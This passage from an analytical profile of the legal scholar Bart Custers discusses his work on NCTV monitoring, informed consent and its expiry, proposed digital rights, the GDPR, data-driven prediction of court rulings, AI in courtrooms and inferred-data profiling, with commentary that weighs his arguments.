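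The government later told the Tweede Kamer that the prevailing view inside the NCTV had always been that the monitoring was legally defensible. It said the NCTV had studied trends such as jihadism and had not investigated individuals. This defence is weak if the report about the preacher is right. Reading a named person's posts to study a trend still involves collecting information about that person, and a weekly report that repeatedly mentions him passes that information on. "Police state" is a strong term for what *NRC* had found, but the narrower legal point does not depend on it.

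The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021), dated the same day as Custers's inaugural lecture, discusses how to strengthen the legal basis for specific NCTV activities. This is at most a partial concession, since a government may also legislate to end a dispute about powers it believes it already has.

In November 2021 Custers discussed on the radio programme *EenVandaag* whether citizens may do more online than the police. Citizens could easily join the online groups where people were organising protests against coronavirus measures, but the authorities could not simply infiltrate them. According to Leiden University's *Bart Custers on EenVandaag about investigative powers of civilians* (2021), he said that citizens may not do more than the police. They sometimes see more but have fewer powers, and they can report a crime they witness. He is right about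 powers, although a police officer might need permission to do what a citizen does by joining a protest group under their own name.

On 5 January 2024 he gave interviews about police use of facial recognition to the broadcaster NOS and the television programme *Nieuwsuur*. The NOS headline was that the police were experimenting with the technology while legislation was lacking. As with the NCTV, the dispute was about whether a public body may start using a tool before a law permits it. That August he helped a fact-checking site examine a false rumour that the supermarket chain Jumbo was using facial recognition on its customers.

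## Research at Leiden on consent, digital rights and AI

### Consent on social media

Custers began researching consent while he was still working for the government and only part-time in Leiden. Social media companies that want to use people's personal data usually ask for their informed consent, which people give after learning what the company will do with the data. Consent is one of several legal grounds for processing personal data in the EU. In *The role of consent in an algorithmic society*, Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2022) called it perhaps the most important ground and the one most often used.

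In the first study, *Informed Consent in Social Media Use* (2013), Custers, van der Hof and colleagues drew criteria for informed consent from the existing literature and surveyed users about their expectations for each. They then checked whether EU data protection law, or the reform that later became the GDPR, contained a matching rule.

A year later, *Privacy Expectations of Social Media Users* (Custers, van der Hof and Schermer, 2014) analysed the privacy policies of eight social network and user-generated content sites, and drew users' expectations from an online survey of 8,621 people in 26 countries. Some criteria did not matter to users, but most of those that did matter appeared in most of the policies.

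That result makes the companies look better than they are, because a sentence in a privacy policy only informs people who read it. Custers later said that almost everyone ticks the box blindly. The EU-funded project CONSENT also found that users knew little about some of these sites' practices and often did not accept them even when they knew more, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In another 2014 article, *The crisis of consent*, Schermer, Custers and Van der Hof suggested that stronger legal protection may lead to weaker consent in data protection.

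In *Click Here to Consent Forever*, Custers (2016) proposed expiry dates for consent. People usually consent when they register and companies rarely ask again, so one click can permit years of data processing that the user no longer wants. In his inaugural lecture he suggested a limit of three or five years, after which consent lapses unless the user renews it. Users can already withdraw consent, but they have to remember that they gave it, whereas an expiry date would end it without any action on their part.

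Expiry dates for consent would lead to more requests. Someone with 90 online accounts would get 30 renewal requests a year under a three-year limit and 18 under a five-year one. Custers counts the large number of consent requests among the reasons consent fails, so expiry dates could lead people to click without reading more often. They would work best for forgotten accounts, which nobody will bother to renew. Custers claimed only that expiry dates may be useful in some situations.

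### Data protection in eight countries

In 2017 Custers published a Dutch report for the WODC that compared the protection of personal data in eight European countries. He wrote the English book that followed, *EU Personal Data Protection in Policy and Practice* (2019), with Alan Sears, Francien Dechesne, I.N. Georgieva, T. Tani and Simone van der Hof, according to Leiden University's list of his publications. The comparison covers legislation, policy and practice. The material on policy and practice is the useful part, because the legislation has been largely the same across the EU since 2018.

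In the inaugural lecture, Custers described the differences that remain between member states. Some only adopted the European rules, while others added detailed laws and policies for particular sectors. Some supervisory authorities have hardly any budget, while others invest heavily in enforcement. Countries also disagree about whether organisations should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Citizens' protection therefore still depends partly on where they live.

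Custers's main complaint about the GDPR, which would remain even if every country enforced it equally well, is that it is mostly about procedure. If an organisation arranges consent, transparency and security properly, the processing is assumed to be fine. He compared harmful processing that meets these requirements to a successful operation after which the patient dies. A lender, for example, could meet them all and still use its data to find desperate people and offer them its worst loans.

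The complaint is slightly overstated, because article 5 of the GDPR already requires processing to be fair. In 2024 Custers and Andreas Häuselmann, whose doctorate he supervised, published a paper on what substantive fairness under article 5 might consist of.

### *The law of the future*

Custers devoted most of the lecture to how technology affects each main field of law. He began by dividing technology into two types. Retrospective technology addresses old problems that people share, such as disease, poverty and conflict. Prospective technology serves people's wishes to exceed ordinary human limits and become more beautiful, faster or smarter, for example through genetic manipulation or cognitive implants. He expected prospective technology to become more important as people solve more of the old problems. It is also harder to predict, and perhaps only the rich will be able to afford it.

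The distinction applies more clearly to uses than to technologies. The same brain implant might restore a stroke patient's memory and improve a healthy student's. To treat these uses differently, a legislator would have to regulate what doctors may use the implant for and decide how poor a memory must be to count as a problem.

Custers used the Dutch constitution as an example of how slowly the law adapts. It protected letters, telephone calls and telegrams, but whether it also protected email or WhatsApp depended on whether one followed its wording or its purpose. Parliament had approved a broader text in 2017, but the amendment needed a second reading, which had not taken place by May 2021. He complained that the whole debate was about updates of this kind, and that nobody asked which rights people would want if they started from nothing.

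Custers proposed several digital rights. A right to be offline would protect people from the pressure of constant connection. He proposed a right to internet access because people increasingly need the internet to file taxes or find a job. A right not to know would let people avoid information about themselves, such as their life expectancy. A right to change one's mind would help people whose feeds keep showing them content based on their old interests, such as a football fan who now wants to read about tennis.

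In *New digital rights*, Custers (2022) expanded the list to nine. The others are the rights to a clean digital slate, to expiry dates for data, to know the value of one's data, to a clean digital environment and to a safe digital environment. He wrote that he was not advocating all of them and wanted to start a debate.

Some of these rights already exist in part. Since 2017 French companies with at least fifty employees have had to agree with staff on the hours when they can be contacted. Finland made a broadband connection of 1 Mbit/s a legal right in 2010. The right to be offline can also conflict with the right to have access. Once everyone has a guaranteed connection, a tax office can more easily justify abolishing the paper form that someone offline depends on.

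A right to know the value of one's data is harder to put into practice. Custers and Gianclaudio Malgieri had proposed it in 2018, arguing that people who exchange their data for a service should know what the data are worth. But Custers acknowledged that there is no accepted way to calculate that value. One person's data may be worth almost nothing until a company combines them with other people's, and data about someone expecting a baby are worth more than most. Putting a price on data might also encourage people to sell something that the EU treats as a fundamental right.

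### The right not to know

Custers's main example of the right not to know is someone with a hereditary condition who applies for life insurance. Applicants who know about such a condition often have to report it and may then be refused or charged a higher premium, whereas those who don't know have nothing to report.

If two sisters carry the same gene and only one has taken a test, the tested sister pays more for the same risk. The rule therefore gives people a reason to avoid a test that might help their doctors. A right not to know doesn't help the tested sister, who already knows. It might stop an insurer from telling the other sister about a risk it has predicted from her data, but the insurer could still double her premium without saying anything, and she might well guess why.

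Protecting her would require a different and much stronger rule that restricts what the insurer may use in its decision. Custers recognised this difficulty but did not solve it. He wrote that a right not to know becomes complicated if companies may still use predictions to categorise people and make decisions about them, as with credit scores.

The right is more convincing when no decision follows. Custers imagined an engaged couple who learn that they will probably divorce within five years. If they know only the general divorce rate, they can still believe they will stay together, but a personal prediction might change what they do.

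Critics say that withholding information from people is paternalistic. Custers replied that not knowing can also support autonomy, because it leaves people free to make their own mistakes. The reply works if the people concerned choose for themselves whether to know. This is awkward to arrange, because a company that asks customers whether they want to hear about their risk of a heart attack already gives them some information by asking.

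### Objections to new rights

A more general objection is that people already have the rights they need. Kettemann and Böck (2024), in *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, start from the premise that people have the same rights online as offline, and ask whether new challenges require new rights. Custers accepts that fundamental rights have lasted because their wording is broad, but he replies that if judges stretch them too far, the rights drift from their original purpose and nobody can predict what they cover. His best example is the right to be offline. A person whose messages are completely confidential has no privacy complaint, but may still be exhausted by having to answer them at midnight.

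Another objection is that too many things already count as fundamental rights. Custers cites the legal scholar Bart van der Sloot, who argues that even the EU's right to data protection is really an ordinary consumer right. Custers leaves open whether each right on his own list belongs in a constitution or in ordinary legislation.

International IDEA's *Rights in the Digital Age* (2025) argues for putting rights in constitutions because they protect them more durably than ordinary laws do. But that durability can also preserve outdated provisions, as it did with the Dutch constitution's protection of telegrams. Finland raised its guaranteed internet speed from 1 to 100 Mbit/s within five years, which would have been difficult if the number had been in its constitution. A constitution could guarantee internet access in general terms and leave the speed to legislation.

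The idea has gained political support. *Relying on digital principles to complement existing rights*, a chapter on the EU's 2022 declaration on digital rights, counts the European Parliament among the proponents of new digital rights and says their arguments have gained force. In December 2020 the Parliament had called for a right to disconnect across the EU. A law may still change little by itself, and Custers cites research that found France's work culture hindered its version.

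### Regulatory balance

Custers ended the lecture by describing what he calls a good regulatory balance, which lies somewhere between too many detailed rules and rules that are too weak. Too many detailed rules are hard to follow and enforce, and they stifle innovation. Weak rules leave people unprotected and can also slow innovation, because nobody invests without trust. He added that the hard part is agreeing on which developments are opportunities and which are threats.

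The idea of a balance is sensible but gives legislators little guidance, as Custers's own criticism of the GDPR shows. He thinks the GDPR creates a thriving market for consultants but fails to prevent serious harm. It is both too burdensome and too weak, so more or less regulation alone would not fix it. The better question is which rules prevent harm without too great a burden. Custers's advice to look to underlying values such as human dignity, well-being and justice helps more with that question than the idea of a balance.

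He also worried that nobody is making these choices. "At present, there's no one in the driver's seat," he said, according to Leiden University's *Technology shouldn’t shape our future; we should*.

### Predicting the Supreme Court

The second half of the lecture was about using data science in legal work. One of Custers's examples of legal big data was a contest that the American professor Theodore Ruger organised to predict US Supreme Court decisions. A computer model built on more than 600 earlier cases competed with 83 law professors and experienced lawyers to predict how each of the nine judges would vote and which side would win.

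The computer and the experts did about equally well on individual votes, predicting 67% to 68% correctly, but the computer predicted 75% of case outcomes correctly and the experts only 59%. Custers explained that the experts could predict the votes of strongly ideological judges but had trouble with the moderates, whose votes the computer predicted better.

Forecasters who predict votes about equally well can differ greatly in how well they predict outcomes, because some votes matter more than others. Suppose four judges always vote one way, four always vote the other way, and the ninth decides. A forecaster who gets only the ninth vote wrong is right on 89% of the votes but names the wrong winner. Another who gets only one losing judge's vote wrong is also right on 89% but names the right winner.

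Custers said the experts had hardly beaten a coin toss. That comparison is fair only if the court upholds and overturns rulings about equally often. If it overturned 70% of them, predicting "overturned" every time would be right 70% of the time, and the computer's 75% would be much less impressive. He also cited a later model by Daniel Katz and colleagues, built on almost 8,000 cases over sixty years, which got 70% of outcomes right, and a model for the European Court of Human Rights that got 79% right. These models were tested on different cases, so the percentages do not show which is best.

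He also saw uses beyond prediction. Software can show which rulings cite each other, so lawyers are less likely to miss an important one. Researchers can also match offenders who received a certain punishment with similar offenders who did not, to find out whether the punishment works.

He was too optimistic about measuring public support for new laws through social media. In his own example, a search found 1,194 messages about Leiden University, of which 14% were positive, 7% negative and 79% neither. The people who post may also differ a lot from those who don't. He also suggested using such analyses to time the launch of a bill, which sounds more like campaigning than better lawmaking.

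### AI in the courtroom

In an undated interview with Leiden University, Custers said that AI systems can do the work of judges and make an objective proposal for a ruling, but that a judge should always check it. As an example, he said it makes no sense to go to court over a bad $100 purchase on eBay, but AI could rule on it quickly and cheaply.

These two views are hard to combine. Most of the saving disappears if a judge has to study every $100 dispute, but a quick glance at the proposal is a weak check, especially once the system has a record of usually being right. One compromise would be for the AI to propose a settlement in small cases and for a judge to hear the case afresh if either side objects. "Objective" is also too generous a description, because such a system can pick up prejudice from past rulings.

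By 2025 lawyers and judges were using general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Custers told Leiden University that the legal questions were far from settled. He asked who owns what a user generates, who is liable if the information is wrong, and who is responsible if the tool shows a discriminatory pattern. If a lawyer submits a brief that cites a ruling the chatbot made up, the client loses time and perhaps the case. It seems right to hold the lawyer responsible first, because the lawyer could have looked the ruling up. Responsibility for a hidden bias is harder to assign, since the lawyer may have no way to find it.

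Anyone who checks an AI's work has to understand roughly what it can and cannot do. Custers argued in a 2024 article that a fair trial requires courts and judges to have a basic understanding of complex technologies, though he doesn't expect lawyers to learn to program. In the lecture he had also pointed out that criminal law regulates how the police collect data but barely regulates how they analyse it, and that suspects may have to prove that a risk profile is wrong. Judges need to be able to question the profile to help those suspects.

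### *Law and Artificial Intelligence* and later articles

Custers and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a colleague at eLaw, edited *Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Its subtitle, *Regulating AI and Applying AI in Legal Practice*, follows the same division as the lecture. According to Leiden University's publication list, they wrote the opening chapter together, and Custers wrote one on AI in criminal law. His chapter covers substantive law, which defines crimes, and procedural law, which governs how authorities investigate and try them. He and Fosch-Villaronga have also written about surgical robots and how social media platforms infer users' gender.

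In *The right to break the law?* (2023), Custers argued that perfect enforcement through technology holds back the development of legal systems. In his lecture, he gave the example of walkers in a park who cut across the grass where the paved path makes a detour. The track they wear shows the planners where the path should have been. If the park used cameras to fine everyone who stepped on the grass, the planners would never find out. Similarly, a court may only get to reconsider a bad law after someone has broken it.

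The argument is strongest for outdated or badly designed rules. It is weaker for rules like the ban on drunk driving, where society learns little from another violation. Imperfect enforcement is also unfair because it depends on where the police patrol, whereas a speed camera checks every passing car. Still, a legislator who automates enforcement should probably first make sure that people can challenge the rule without breaking it.

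Custers's work on inferred data returns to the group profiles of his dissertation. In 2024 he and Helena Vrabec, who had earlier published with him as Helena Ursic, wrote about how people's rights over their personal data apply to inferred data and profiles. One of two problems with these rights that Custers had described in the lecture is that people often cannot verify a prediction. They can easily tell whether an algorithm has guessed their income correctly, but not whether they have a 20% chance of a heart attack within five years, because that figure may have been right even if they never have one.

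They also cannot do much to change a prediction, because it depends on other people's data. Someone with a poor credit score may ask which of their own data the company used, but privacy law keeps them from seeing the records of the customers the company compared them with. In the interview about AI rulings, Custers described neighbours at numbers 187 and 187A who discovered they paid different home insurance premiums, because the insurer had given 187A a different risk profile. He said this was legal, though people might object to it morally.

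Sharing less data does not keep people out of such profiles. Custers pointed out that a company can still classify someone who is rarely online, perhaps as introverted, concerned about privacy or bad with computers.
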